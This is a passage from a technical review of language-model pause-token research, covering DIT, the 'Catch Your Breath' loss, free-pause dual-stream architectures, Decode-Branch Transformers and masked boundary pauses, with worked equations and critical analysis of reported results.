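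Pauses placed before the solution don't interrupt its text, so they are a fairer baseline for DIT. DIT beat this baseline in six of nine cases and did worse in the other three, including AQUA with both of the stronger models.

### Does DIT add computation?

Kim, Kim and Thorne mention only one version that inserts pauses at inference, the one that places them before the solution. DIT decides where to put pauses by ranking the tokens of a finished solution, which doesn't exist yet for a new question. The model also doesn't learn to write pauses itself, because the loss is masked on those tokens. So it probably answers without pauses. If so, DIT's gains must come from the pauses' effect on training, not from extra computation at inference.

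This may also explain why a pause after every word was so harmful. All three models fell to between 17 and 20 per cent on AQUA, where guessing among five options would score 20. A model trained this way gets hardly any practice at predicting a word directly from the previous one, which it has to do if it then writes without pauses.

In a preliminary experiment, Kim, Kim and Thorne did count the pauses toward the loss, so that the model learned when to write them. This version of DIT comes closest to letting the model decide when to pause. Phi-2 scored 47.2 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 52.1 after ordinary fine-tuning in the same set of runs and 56.3 when the pauses were masked from the loss. Unmasked pauses at regular places did better, scoring 53.8 at the ends of sentences and 53.9 before the calculator annotations in GSM8K's solutions. It is easier for a model to learn to pause after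 every sentence than to learn to pause wherever the next word will be improbable.

The number of pauses made little consistent difference to accuracy. With Phi-2 on GSM8K, five single pauses did better than one, three, seven or ten, but there was no trend. Replacing each single pause with a block of three to ten lowered accuracy, and longer blocks lowered it more. If the benefit came from having more positions to compute in, one would expect longer blocks to help.

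Kim, Kim and Thorne's own explanation is also about training. They found that the training loss was higher with DIT than without it, even excluding the pauses. An unfamiliar token before a difficult word makes that word even less probable, which raises its loss. They argue that the model then concentrates on the difficult words. They compare this to focal loss, a training objective that replaces −log p with −(1 − p)^γ log p. With γ = 2, a word predicted with probability 0.9 keeps only 1 per cent of its usual loss, while one predicted with probability 0.1 keeps 81 per cent.

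The comparison is not quite right, because a larger loss doesn't necessarily produce a larger update. In next-token training, the gradient on the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If a pause lowers p from 0.01 to 0.001, the loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9, but the size of the gradient only rises from 0.99 to 0.999, because for the least probable words it is already close to its maximum of 1.

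DIT may also help by limiting how much the model changes to fit those words. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to predict each solution's exact wording, even where that wording is arbitrary. With DIT, the model predicts the five most surprising tokens from pauses, so what it does at the positions it uses in its own answers may change less. Kim and colleagues, whose 2026 comparison of placements includes DIT, saw masked pauses protect earlier learning in their experiment with number sequences. A simple test would be to leave the same five tokens out of the loss and insert no pauses, but Kim, Kim and Thorne don't report one.

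Low probability is a poor guide to where more computation would help. In one of the paper's examples, one pause falls in the middle of the name "Janet" and others fall around the hash signs that introduce every final answer. Galashov and colleagues object that DIT can't distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. A word may be improbable because the text could reasonably continue in many ways, or because the model hasn't yet worked out how it continues, and more computation can reduce only the second kind.

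### Answering "don't know"

In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, wanted the model to learn this distinction itself. They released the paper in October 2025 and have since revised it. One of them, Vaishnavh Nagarajan, also worked on the 2023 pause experiments.

"Catch Your Breath" criticizes ordinary pause training for counting only the output at the last pause. If two pauses follow "Donald lost his", the model can't output "mind" until the second pause, even if it could have predicted it straight away. The paper's method lets the model answer at any step or output "don't know" to get another pause.

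Suppose the model has up to M steps for each word, namely the current token and M − 1 pauses. At step i, it outputs "don't know" with probability dᵢ. If it does answer, it gives the correct token with probability tᵢ. At the last step it has to answer, so d_M = 0. To answer at step i, it must have said "don't know" at every earlier step, so the probability of answering there is

sᵢ = d₁ × d₂ × … × dᵢ₋₁ × (1 − dᵢ).

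The expected accuracy is the sum of the tᵢ, each weighted by the probability of answering at that step, and the loss is its negative logarithm:

loss = −log(s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + … + s_M t_M).

For example, take three steps with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and "don't know" probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 at the first two.

| Step | Chance of reaching it | Chance of answering there | Accuracy | Product |
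|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.810 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The expected accuracy is 0.865, so the loss is −log 0.865 = 0.145. Ordinary pause training would count only the last step, so the loss would be −log 0.5 = 0.693, even though the model had a good answer at the start.

The loss also trains the model to choose when to wait. After a "don't know" at step 1, the expected accuracy is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, well below the 0.9 available immediately. Raising d₁ from 0.1 to 0.2 would lower the overall accuracy to 0.83 and raise the loss to 0.186, so training pushes d₁ down. If the accuracies came in the opposite order, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, training would push d₁ up. In general, the gradient favours waiting whenever the expected accuracy from the next step onwards is higher than the accuracy now. It doesn't favour waiting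 for a word that is hard to predict at every step, whereas DIT can't distinguish such a word from one that becomes easier to predict after a wait.

Each step's prediction gets a share of the training signal proportional to its value in the last column of the table. In the example, step 1 gets about 94 per cent and the other two steps about 3 per cent each. If the model never outputs "don't know" at the start of training, the later steps get no signal and can't improve, so training doesn't push the model to start using them. To prevent this, Galashov and colleagues take an unused token from the vocabulary to stand for "don't know" and add a constant to its score, which gives it a prior probability of 0.9. They found that prior probabilities of at least 0.9 worked best.

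The full version of the loss has two more settings. Let ωᵢ be the probability that the model's time runs out at step i. The chance of answering at that step becomes

sᵢ = (ωᵢ + (1 − dᵢ)(ωᵢ₊₁ + … + ω_M)) × d₁ × … × dᵢ₋₁.

The first term applies when the model must answer because time is up, and the second applies when it answers although it could have waited. In most experiments, all the probability is on ω_M, and this formula reduces to the earlier one. The other setting multiplies the accuracy at step i by a discount such as 0.99ⁱ⁻¹, so the model benefits from waiting one more step only if that improves its accuracy by more than about 1 per cent.

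### Results on ordinary text

Galashov and colleagues fine-tuned two Google models, Gemma1-2B and Gemma3-4B, on 6.4 million sequences from C4, the collection of web pages that Goyal and colleagues also used. Each sequence had 2,048 tokens, or 8,192 positions with three pauses after every token. They also trained the smaller model from scratch on 56 times as much text. The table shows the perplexity on C4 text held back from training.

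| Training | Gemma3-4B, fine-tuned | Gemma1-2B, fine-tuned | Gemma1-2B, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 10.670 | 12.173 | 12.893 |
| No pauses, four times the text | 10.694 | 11.953 | – |
| Ordinary training, 1 pause | 10.512 | 12.098 | – |
| Ordinary training, 2 pauses | 10.422 | 12.024 | – |
| Ordinary training, 3 pauses | 10.359 | 11.983 | 12.500 |
| New loss, 1 pause | 10.351 | 11.865 | – |
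| New loss, 2 pauses | 10.210 | 11.758 | – |
| New loss, 3 pauses | 10.131 | 11.657 | 12.054 |

With three pauses, the new loss lowered perplexity by a further 2.2 per cent for Gemma3-4B, 2.7 per cent for Gemma1-2B and 3.6 per cent in the run from scratch, compared with ordinary pause training. One pause with the new loss gave lower perplexity than three with the ordinary loss. Galashov and colleagues repeated the main Gemma3-4B runs three times with the training data in different orders, and the perplexities agreed to within 0.005, so the differences are not noise from data order.

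Ordinary pauses account for 57 per cent of the total reduction in loss for Gemma3-4B, 36 per cent for the fine-tuned Gemma1-2B and 46 per cent in the run from scratch. The new loss function accounts for the rest without extra computation, since both methods process the same positions.

It is less clear that the new loss works by letting the model choose when to answer, as Galashov and colleagues believe. They tested this by imposing random deadlines, which made perplexity much worse. But the ordinary version in their experiments has no random deadlines, since the model always gets three pauses and answers at the last one. The test therefore doesn't reproduce the difference between the methods.

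Averaging could also explain part of the improvement. The new loss treats the model's prediction as a weighted average of up to four predictions, one from each step. A word that one step gets badly wrong then adds little to the loss if another step gets it right. Suppose two steps with equal weight assign probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9 to the correct word. The average probability is 0.455, which gives a loss of 0.79, while the separate losses of the two steps average 2.36. Combining several predictions often improves the result even if the weights are the same for every word. A comparison with a fixed-weight version would show how much the timing adds, but the paper doesn't include one.

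Two variants of the method, which both push the model towards a chosen distribution of stopping times, give indirect evidence on whether timing matters. In one, the stopping time hardly varied from word to word, and perplexity was clearly worse. That fits the idea that timing matters, but this variant also averages the logarithms of the accuracies instead of the accuracies themselves, so the worse perplexity may partly come from losing the advantage of averaging the predictions.

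### The same computation spent on more text

Adding three pauses after every token quadruples the number of positions, so Galashov and colleagues included a compute-matched baseline. Its training sequences contain 8,192 tokens of real text instead of 2,048. The new loss beats this baseline on both models, and on Gemma1-2B it does so even with one pause per token, which takes about half the computation.

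Ordinary pause training passes the same test on Gemma3-4B, with a perplexity of 10.359 against 10.694 for the longer-text baseline. On Gemma1-2B it fails narrowly, with 11.983 against 11.953, so adding three ordinary pauses to each token was slightly less useful than training on more text. The paper shows this result in a chart and an appendix table, but its discussion of the chart compares the longer-text baseline only with the new loss.

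The longer-text baseline for Gemma3-4B is a little suspicious. Four times as much text should have lowered perplexity, as it did with Gemma1-2B, but perplexity rose slightly from 10.670 to 10.694. Galashov and colleagues chose the learning rate from trials on Gemma1-2B that didn't include the longer-text baseline, so it may not have suited this run. If the baseline was poorly tuned, the comparison overstates the advantage of pauses on Gemma3-4B. The comparison on Gemma1-2B is safer, and there the new loss with three pauses has 2.5 per cent lower perplexity than the longer-text baseline.

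These baselines also match the pause models' computation only during training. At inference, the longer-text model processes one position per token while the pause models process four, so a baseline that matched them there would need to be larger. The run from scratch has no compute-matched baseline of either kind, so its larger gain is harder to interpret.

Galashov and colleagues also measure the improvement by how much training text the new loss needs. On Gemma1-2B, it matched the model without pauses using a third of the text, and beat ordinary pause training using less than two-thirds. It also used less computation than ordinary pause training, because the two methods do the same amount of computation per token. But it used about four-thirds as much computation as the model without pauses, because it processed a third of the text at four positions per token. This trade makes sense when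 good text is scarce and computing power is plentiful.

### Tests of knowledge and reasoning

The downstream tests used the fine-tuned Gemma3-4B models with three pauses after every token of the questions and answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. For GSM8K, Galashov and colleagues fine-tuned the models further on its training problems, and the scores for the two pause methods are averages of ten runs.

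| Training | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 24.7 | 49.2 | 47.6 |
| Ordinary pause training | 24.7 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| New loss | 27.9 | 54.0 | 53.9 |

On GSM8K, the model trained with the new loss scored 6.3 points higher than the model without pauses, but ordinary pause training accounted for 5.6 of those points. The remaining 0.75 points are a small but statistically significant gain (p = 0.019). On MMLU, ordinary pauses added 3.5 points and the new loss another 1.3. On HellaSwag, the model without pauses and the one with ordinary pauses both scored at chance level (25%, since each question has four possible endings), so we can't tell from this test whether ordinary pauses help.

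These tests don't include the longer-text baseline, so more ordinary text might have produced some of the same gains, as it did for perplexity on Gemma1-2B.

In these tests, the model took the most probable output at each step, which could be "don't know", instead of averaging its predictions over the steps. The advantage on MMLU and GSM8K therefore can't come from averaging at inference, though training with the average may have improved the predictions.

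### Where the model pauses

The model's "don't know" probabilities show how many steps it tends to use after each token. It used few steps after "isn", "didn" and "according", where the next token is nearly certain, and the most after plural nouns such as "devices", "students" and "patients". It usually used few steps after single letters and words such as "New" and "of", but the number varied widely with context. In one sample text, it paused for a long time after "traditional" and didn't slow down in a string of digits.

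A plural noun can be followed by a verb, a preposition, a comma or a full stop, so the pattern might only reflect how many ways the text could continue. To check whether waiting was useful, Galashov and colleagues compared the "don't know" probability at each step with the improvement in accuracy at the next step. The rank correlations were 0.38, 0.16 and 0.27 for the three steps at which the model could wait. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model waits most where waiting helps most. The measured correlations are positive but low, so the model has learned only a little about when to wait.

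One reason may be that the basic loss does not penalize unnecessary waiting. If accuracy is the same at every step, the gradient on the "don't know" probability is zero, so training does not lower it from its high starting value. Some of the model's pauses may therefore result from that starting value. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the model answered noticeably earlier and perplexity rose only slightly, so much of the waiting had helped little. However, the discount hardly changed the correlations.

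The model's decision determines only which output to read. At inference, Galashov and colleagues insert the maximum number of pauses after every token, just as in training. If the model answers at the first step, it still processes the other three positions, and later words can attend to them. If it outputs "don't know", the next input is still the pause that would have come anyway. The choice therefore adds no serial depth to the computation.

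Galashov and colleagues call the overhead of the unused pauses trivial, because the hardware can process them in parallel with the token they follow. This is a fair description of the waiting time as long as the hardware has spare capacity, but the model still does about four times as much arithmetic as one without pauses and needs a KV cache about four times as large. They also describe a version that inserts a variable number of pauses, which could save computation on easy words, but leave it to future research.

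### Why pauses worked in fine-tuning

Goyal and colleagues found that pauses gave mixed results when a model was trained with them only during fine-tuning. In the newer experiments, even ordinary pause training improved both Gemma models, although neither had been trained with pauses before. Galashov and colleagues suggest that three changes to the method may explain the difference.

They gave each consecutive pause after a word its own token and embedding, whereas Goyal and colleagues used copies of one token. This would help if Vennam and colleagues are right that a single shared embedding receives conflicting signals. *Seq-VCR* (2024) raises a similar suspicion after finding no link between the difficulty of a multiplication task and the number of identical pauses it needed.

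Consecutive pauses also share one position index, the number the model uses to work out how far apart two tokens are. During pretraining, the model learned to use distances between words. If three pauses between neighbouring words each had their own index, the words would be four places apart instead of one, and attention patterns that depend on distance might stop working. With a shared index, adding more pauses doesn't increase the distance between the words.

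These two changes probably depend on each other. Without separate identities, pauses with the same index would start from the same vector and attend to almost the same text, so they would compute nearly the same thing.

The last change is that a pause follows every token, while Goyal and colleagues inserted pauses in pretraining at random and much less often. The model can therefore always expect a pause, and it gets far more practice with them. But predictability alone can't explain the different results, because in fine-tuning Goyal and colleagues also put pauses in a predictable place, between the question and the answer.

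Galashov and colleagues also fine-tuned on much more data, about 13 billion tokens of general web text, and measured perplexity on the same kind of text. This is closer to a second round of pretraining than to fine-tuning on one task. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned on each task's training examples and measured the accuracy of the answers. A model trained on some 39 billion pauses has a much better chance of learning to use them, whichever pause tokens are used and wherever they are placed. Galashov and colleagues didn't test these changes one at a time, so any of them could have made the difference.

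## Extra computation without extra positions

Galashov and colleagues added three pauses after every token, which quadrupled the number of positions their model had to process and store. Langford and colleagues, at Microsoft and Cornell University, give every prediction a second computation without adding positions, and call this a free pause. In a billion-parameter model, most of the free pause's advantage disappears when compute is held equal, but a little remains if the model starts using it only late in training.

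### One vector with two jobs

The design rests on a hypothesis that Monea and colleagues call state-prediction separation. They suppose that a vector's two jobs, predicting the next token and supplying keys and values to later positions, compete, so that using separate vectors for them would lower the loss. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, training adjusts the computation at position i by the gradient of

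ℓᵢ + (ℓᵢ₊₁ + ℓᵢ₊₂ + …).

The first term trains position i to predict the next token. The terms in brackets reach position i only through its keys and values, and train it to store information, or "state", that is useful for later predictions. In "the cat sat on the mat", the vector at "cat" has to predict "sat" and also help the model predict "mat" four words later.

Predicting the next token and preparing for later ones need not conflict much, because whatever helps with the first may also help with the second. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested this on a 124-million-parameter model by blocking the gradients from later losses to earlier positions. The loss rose only from 3.28 to 3.40 nats, so later positions mostly use by-products of earlier predictions. They also trained a second model only to predict the next token, using the ordinary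 model's stored states for earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26 nats, which suggests that removing the need to prepare for later tokens lowered the loss by about 0.02 nats. Such preparation mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also points to a mild conflict. In Google's Gemma 2, the features that developed in training to help at later positions contributed less to predicting several tokens ahead than the features that developed to predict the next token.

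### How the free pause works

The model runs two streams with the same parameters. The state stream is an ordinary transformer pass that starts from the embedding of each token. The prediction stream starts from one learned vector, the same at every position. If sₖ and pₖ are the two vectors at position k, each layer computes

s′ₖ = Layer(sₖ; s₁, …, sₖ)

p′ₖ = Layer(pₖ; s₁, …, sₖ),

where the vectors after the semicolon supply the keys and values. The prediction stream forms queries but writes no keys or values, so neither stream ever reads pₖ at another position. Training applies the loss only to the output of the prediction stream, and the state stream learns entirely from how useful its keys and values are.

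An ordinary pause takes up context positions, KV cache entries and decoding steps, and the free pause adds none of these. With an ordinary pause after every word, a text of 1,000 tokens fills 2,000 context positions and 2,000 KV cache entries, while with the free pause it fills 1,000 of each. At each layer, the prediction stream needs only the keys and values that the state stream computes for that layer, so the two streams can move through the 24 layers together and the serial path stays the same length.

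The prompt requires no extra computation, because the model doesn't have to predict words it has already been given and so runs the prediction stream only from the prompt's last token onwards. From there the arithmetic per token nearly doubles, but a model that writes one token at a time usually spends most of its time fetching parameters and cached values from memory, and both streams can use the same fetch. Langford and colleagues found that a single decoding step took within about 1 per cent of the normal time. Monea and colleagues, whose design keeps a few recent prediction vectors in memory, generated 6 to 10 per cent fewer tokens per second in a full run with 16 texts at once. The extra arithmetic would slow a server more if it handled enough texts together to keep its processors busy.

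Wu, Yan and colleagues used this idea before it had its name. In *Efficient Pretraining Length Scaling* (2025), they fed every token to the model twice, made the prediction at the second copy and discarded most of that copy's keys and values. After 500 billion tokens, the training loss of a 1.2-billion-parameter model was 2.576 nats, against 2.601 for the standard version. The gain of 0.025 nats is close to what Langford and colleagues found, although the 2025 work aimed only to add computation and did not give the standard model more text to compensate.

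### What the gain is worth at equal cost

After 100 billion tokens, the loss was 2.8673 nats per token with the free pause and 2.8957 without it. This difference raises the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token from 5.5 to 5.7 per cent. A loss of one nat on a token means that the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/e, about 37 per cent.

During training, the second stream runs at every position, because every position has a next token to predict. To reduce the computation, Langford and colleagues also tried switching the stream on partway through training. This is easy because the free pause adds only one vector to the parameters. Switching it on after 42.5 per cent of training gave a loss of 2.8691, nearly as low as with the stream on throughout.

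The table converts each version's gain into an equivalent amount of training text, based on the standard model's gain of about 0.037 nats each time its training text doubles. The cost columns show computation as a multiple of what the standard model uses for 100 billion tokens. A minus sign means the standard model is ahead.

| Second stream used | Loss | Standard model needs this much text to match it | Training time | Arithmetic | Lead at equal time | Lead at equal arithmetic |
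|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 2.8673 | 1.70 times | 1.57 | 1.90 | 0.005 | −0.006 |
| After 42.5% of training | 2.8691 | 1.65 times | 1.33 | 1.52 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| After 75% of training | 2.8756 | 1.46 times | 1.14 | 1.23 | 0.013 | 0.009 |

Using the second stream throughout training gives the same benefit as training on 70 per cent more text. It increases training time by less than 70 per cent, but arithmetic by more than that. When the second stream is switched on late in training, the benefit outweighs both the added time and the added arithmetic, because most of it arrives within about 15 billion tokens of the switch.

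The largest lead, 0.013 nats, makes the correct token about 1.3 per cent more probable in relative terms. In text compression, it would save about 19 of the roughly 4,170 bits needed for every 1,000 tokens. The gain is small but worth having in pretraining, since a standard model would need 28 per cent more training text to improve as much.

It is harder to say whether leads of this size are real. Langford and colleagues rely on one main run per version, at one model size, and argue from experience that the differences exceed the noise. Monea and colleagues ran three seeds for each of their designs at 131 million parameters, and their test statistics suggest that two runs of the same design differ by 0.003 or 0.004 nats by chance. On that evidence, the leads of 0.012 and 0.013 nats are probably real, while a difference of 0.005 in either direction could be chance. The noise may be smaller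 in a larger model.

Langford and colleagues also had the two streams share one feed-forward computation per position. This cut the training time of the full version from 1.57 to 1.35 times the standard but lost some of the gain. Compared with a standard model trained with the same, slightly smaller batches, the loss was 0.024 nats lower with the second stream throughout training and 0.010 nats lower when it started after 75 per cent of training. If doubling the training text lowers the loss by the same 0.037 nats here, the improvements at equal training time are about 0.008 and 0.005 nats. Sharing therefore seems worthwhile only when the second stream runs for most of the training.

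All these estimates assume that the standard model would use the extra computation to train on more text. Since it already had 100 tokens per parameter, a larger model might have been a better use of that computation, though it would also have needed more computation to run. Monea and colleagues chose the best combination of model size and amount of text for each design at each compute budget. The standard model was better by 0.045 nats at the smallest budget, 1.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The two were level at 2.1 × 10²⁰, and their own design was better by 0.020 nats at the largest budget.

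### Computation, separation or memory

The free pause gives each prediction a second computation and its own place, separate from the vector that stores the context. It adds no memory slots, so extra memory can't explain its gain. Langford and colleagues trained no version that would separate the effects of these two changes, but Monea and colleagues did for the earlier design, which inserts a token after every word.

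They compared their design, which keeps only the words in long-term memory, with two others that use the same inserted tokens. One is the control that combines both jobs at the inserted token. The other keeps the keys and values of every position, much like adding one ordinary pause after each word. The table shows how much each design lowered the loss, in nats.

| Parameters | Extra computation, jobs combined | All positions kept | Jobs separated | First column as a share of the third |
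|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.042 | 50% |
| 131 million | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.048 | 60% |
| 379 million | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.058 | 64% |
| 831 million | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.067 | 67% |
| 1.68 billion | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.068 | 71% |

In Monea and colleagues' results, separation adds about 0.02 nats at every model size, while the gain from extra computation more than doubles between the smallest model and the largest. The growing advantage of their design, which they expect to continue in larger models, therefore comes from the extra computation alone. These figures fit poorly with their conclusion that separation matters more than extra computation.

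The 0.02 nats are nonetheless consistent and match what Wu, Morris and Levine found when a model only had to predict. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the two experiments used different texts and the 2024 experiment gave the predicting model its own parameters.

Part of the 0.02 may also come from where the memory is kept. In another variant, Monea and colleagues predicted at the word and kept the memory at the inserted token. This also separates the jobs, but it did worse than their main design at every setting they tried, and much worse when the model could attend directly to only a few recent words. An inserted token starts from a generic vector and has to get the identity of its word through attention, so it may be a poor place to store memory. The design that combines the jobs has the same disadvantage.

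They also checked whether the model divides the work between word positions and prediction positions. Compared with a standard model, gradients from later losses were stronger at the word positions and weaker at the prediction positions. When they limited the memory to the last 64 words, performance fell 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in the model that separates the two jobs as in the one that combines them. Training evidently divides the work as intended, but these results don't establish how much the division lowers the loss.

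Extra memory slots gave no visible benefit. Keeping every position nearly doubled peak memory and took about 2.5 times the standard amount of arithmetic on a 4,096-token text, yet the loss was higher than when the model discarded the old prediction vectors. Langford and colleagues lowered the loss by another 0.0047 nats by letting each prediction also see the previous 64 prediction vectors, but they judged this gain too small to justify a second pass that took 22 per cent longer.

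### Decode-Branch Transformers

Liu, Wang and Zhao (2026) independently developed nearly the same architecture in *Decode-Branch Transformers*. Their second path, or branch, also reads the main path's keys and values and writes none. But it starts from a second embedding of the current word instead of a generic vector, and it receives some of the main path's intermediate results directly.

The more important difference is that both paths predict. If the main path gives the correct token probability p and the branch gives it q, the loss is

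−log(αp + (1 − α)q).

The weight α is the sum of the squares of the main path's probabilities, with a minimum of 0.5. When the main path puts nearly all its probability on one word, α is close to 1. When it spreads its probability evenly over ten words, the sum is 0.1, so α is set to 0.5. The main path therefore gets at least half the weight and still has to do both jobs.

According to the separation hypothesis, that should be a disadvantage. But when Liu and colleagues let the main path predict as well, instead of only the branch, the loss fell at every amount of text they tried. With 2 billion tokens, the complete version of a small 12-layer model reached a loss of 3.240 nats, against about 3.28 for the standard model. Averaging two predictions can lower the loss by itself, as it may have done in *Catch Your Breath*, so the result doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it shows that a second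 computation can help a good deal without strict separation of the jobs.

In their own test at equal computation, Liu and colleagues trained the standard model on 40 billion tokens and the branch model on 20 billion, and the branch model finished with the lower loss. They point out that a small model trained on so much text is approaching the lowest loss it can reach, which makes training on more text a weak baseline.

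A stricter test used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. The standard model had 250 million parameters and used four experts per token. The branch model split four experts between its two paths, and its branch reused the main path's attention results, so the arithmetic for each generated token was practically the same. With two experts on each path, the branch model matched the standard model's loss but needed half as much expert computation to read the prompt. With three experts on the main path and one on the branch, its loss was lower than the standard model's. When Liu and colleagues kept four experts on the main path and increased the number on the branch from 2 to 16, the loss fell with every increase.

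## Pause tokens that change fine-tuning

The free pause and its relatives give the model extra computation every time it predicts a word. Kim and colleagues (2026) studied pauses that are present only during fine-tuning. They argue that these pauses help the model learn the new task while losing less of what it learned in pretraining. Their method beat ordinary fine-tuning on average in every model they tried. But half of the average gain in mathematics comes from a test with 40 problems, and the evidence that the model forgets less is weaker than the evidence that it scores higher.

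### Moving a prediction to the pause

Fine-tuning can damage a model's existing knowledge. Ye, Yang and colleagues found in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* that models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14 per cent worse on factual questions than models fine-tuned on 240.

Kim and colleagues' method, masked boundary pauses, puts one pause after each reasoning step in the training solutions, or after each line of a program, and leaves the prediction of the pause out of the loss. Suppose a solution reads "10 − 4 = 6. So Anne is 8." Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to predict "So" at the full stop, although the second sentence could just as well have begun with "Then" or "Anne". With a masked pause in between, the model is trained to predict "So" at the pause instead, as in the "cat" example, and the full stop has no target.

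The method uses simple rules, mostly based on line breaks, to find the boundaries. Unlike DIT, it needs no extra forward pass to place the pauses. A mathematics solution gets about 16 pauses and a program about 27.

Kim and colleagues describe no step that inserts pauses at inference, so the model apparently answers without them, as with DIT. If so, it has to begin each new step directly after a full stop, which fine-tuning didn't directly train it to do, and must rely on what it learned before fine-tuning. They don't report results on real tasks with pauses present at inference.

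### Forgetting in a model of number sequences

The idea comes partly from the experiment with number sequences, in which pauses protected what a small transformer had learned first. The sequences contain numbers from 0 to 36 and follow the rule

xₜ₊₁ = (aₜxₜ + bₜ) mod 37,

where "mod 37" means the remainder after division by 37. A regime is a fixed list of values for a and b. If a regime starts with a = 3 and b = 30, the number after 5 is 45 mod 37 = 8. If another starts with a = 2 and b = 1, it is 11.

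After training on a second regime, loss on the first was about 6 nats without pauses and about 1.5 with them. Guessing evenly among 37 numbers would give a loss of ln 37 ≈ 3.6 nats, so the model without pauses did worse than guessing, probably because it had become confident in the second regime's answers.

However, Kim and colleagues tested the two versions differently. They measured loss on the first regime without pauses for both, but on the second regime they included pauses for the model that had trained with them. That model could use the pauses to tell the regimes apart and apply a different rule to each. The other model had no such signal at the start of a sequence, where it couldn't predict both 8 and 11 as the number after 5. In real use, the fine-tuned model has to do its new task without pauses, so a test on the second regime without pauses would have been more realistic.

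The advantage was smaller in a longer version of the experiment. After training on the second regime, loss on the first regime was 5.8 nats without pauses and 2.7 with them, or about half as much, compared with a quarter in the shorter version. After a fourth regime, the losses were 8.8 without pauses and 6.0 with them, and by then both models did worse than guessing.

### When the theorem favours pauses

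Kim and colleagues also prove a theorem about how many of the model's old predictions survive. A model gives every possible next token a score, and its first choice leads the runner-up by some margin. If fine-tuning moves each score by at most δ, the first choice can lose δ while its rival gains δ, so it survives wherever its margin was more than 2δ. Let Φ(r) be the share of old inputs with a margin above r. Then

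share retained after ordinary fine-tuning ≥ Φ(2δ),

share retained with masked pauses ≥ Φ(2βδ).

For example, if ten inputs have margins of 1, 2, …, 10 and δ is 3, ordinary fine-tuning is certain to preserve the four with margins above 6. If β is 0.5, masked pauses are certain to preserve the seven with margins above 3.

The key condition is that β is less than 1. This holds if learning from the pause changes the parameters in directions that disturb old predictions less than learning from the full stop does, and if the model doesn't need much more training to fit the new task. The paper reports no measurement of β, so the theorem doesn't show that pauses help in any particular model. Both formulas are also only lower limits, so a better guarantee doesn't ensure better retention. The proof assumes that fine-tuning changes the model only slightly, which is hard to reconcile with an experiment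 in which loss on the first regime rose to 6 nats.

### What the last token of a step holds

In the second pilot, Kim and colleagues tested what the model stores at the end of a step. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 3,000 synthetic arithmetic problems in which every step ends in a whole number. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read that number from the last-layer vector at the step's full stop, and a second probe to read the answer to the next step. The table shows each probe's accuracy.

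| Model | Current step's answer | Next step's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.182 | 0.075 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| Pauses trained as targets | 0.270 | 0.094 |
| Masked pauses | 0.282 | 0.104 |

The proposed explanation is that a full stop can hold more information about the reasoning so far when it no longer has to predict the next word. Nearly all of the change came from where the pause was placed, and masking added little.

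Later steps probably cannot use this information, because later positions attend to the inputs of each layer, and the last layer's output is used only to predict the next token. The number may have been equally readable in earlier layers of all the models, and ordinary fine-tuning may have overwritten it at the top of the network. Probing earlier layers would settle this.

Another measurement, made on real problems, estimates how much the end of a step reveals about the final answer. On GSM8K, boundary pauses score 6.31 and ordinary fine-tuning scores 1.43. These scores are logarithms, so 6.31 corresponds to a change about two million times the original model's value. The formula multiplies each estimate by the probability of the whole text, which is tiny for a long solution. A model that assigns the text a higher probability can therefore score far higher without its steps revealing any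 more about the answer.

### Gains in mathematics and code

For the main tests, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 83,000 mathematics problems. They report the average score on five benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, MATH-500, AMC23 (problems from a school competition) and Minerva (university-level science and mathematics). The last column shows the gain without AMC23.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Boundary pauses | Gain | Gain without AMC23 |
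|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.1 | 33.4 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.9 | 46.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 51.0 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 51.4 | 53.9 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 61.3 | 63.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.5 | 66.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

AMC23 has 40 problems but counts for a fifth of the average, so one problem moves the average by half a point. With Qwen3 1.7B, the pause version solved 15 AMC23 problems and the ordinary version solved 11. That difference accounts for 2.0 of the 2.5 points gained. Across the six models, AMC23 accounts for half of the gain. The average also counts the MATH-500 problems twice, because MATH-500 is a subset of MATH.

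The results are steadier on the two largest tests, GSM8K and MATH. On GSM8K, four models improved by 0.2 to 1.4 points, while Qwen3 4B lost 1.3 and Qwen3 8B lost 0.4. On MATH, which has 5,000 problems, all six models improved, by 0.3 to 4.7 points. The standard error of such a difference is about one point, so only the gains of 3.2 points for Llama 3.2 1B and 4.7 for Llama 3.1 8B are clearly larger than chance variation. Still, a small general benefit is likely, because all six models improved.

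The average of four programming scores rose by 2.5 points for Qwen3 1.7B, 1.5 for Qwen3 4B, 0.6 for Qwen3 8B and 0.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result means little, because the paper lists a learning rate of 10⁻⁸ for that model, which is so low that training can hardly have changed it.

### Placement and masking

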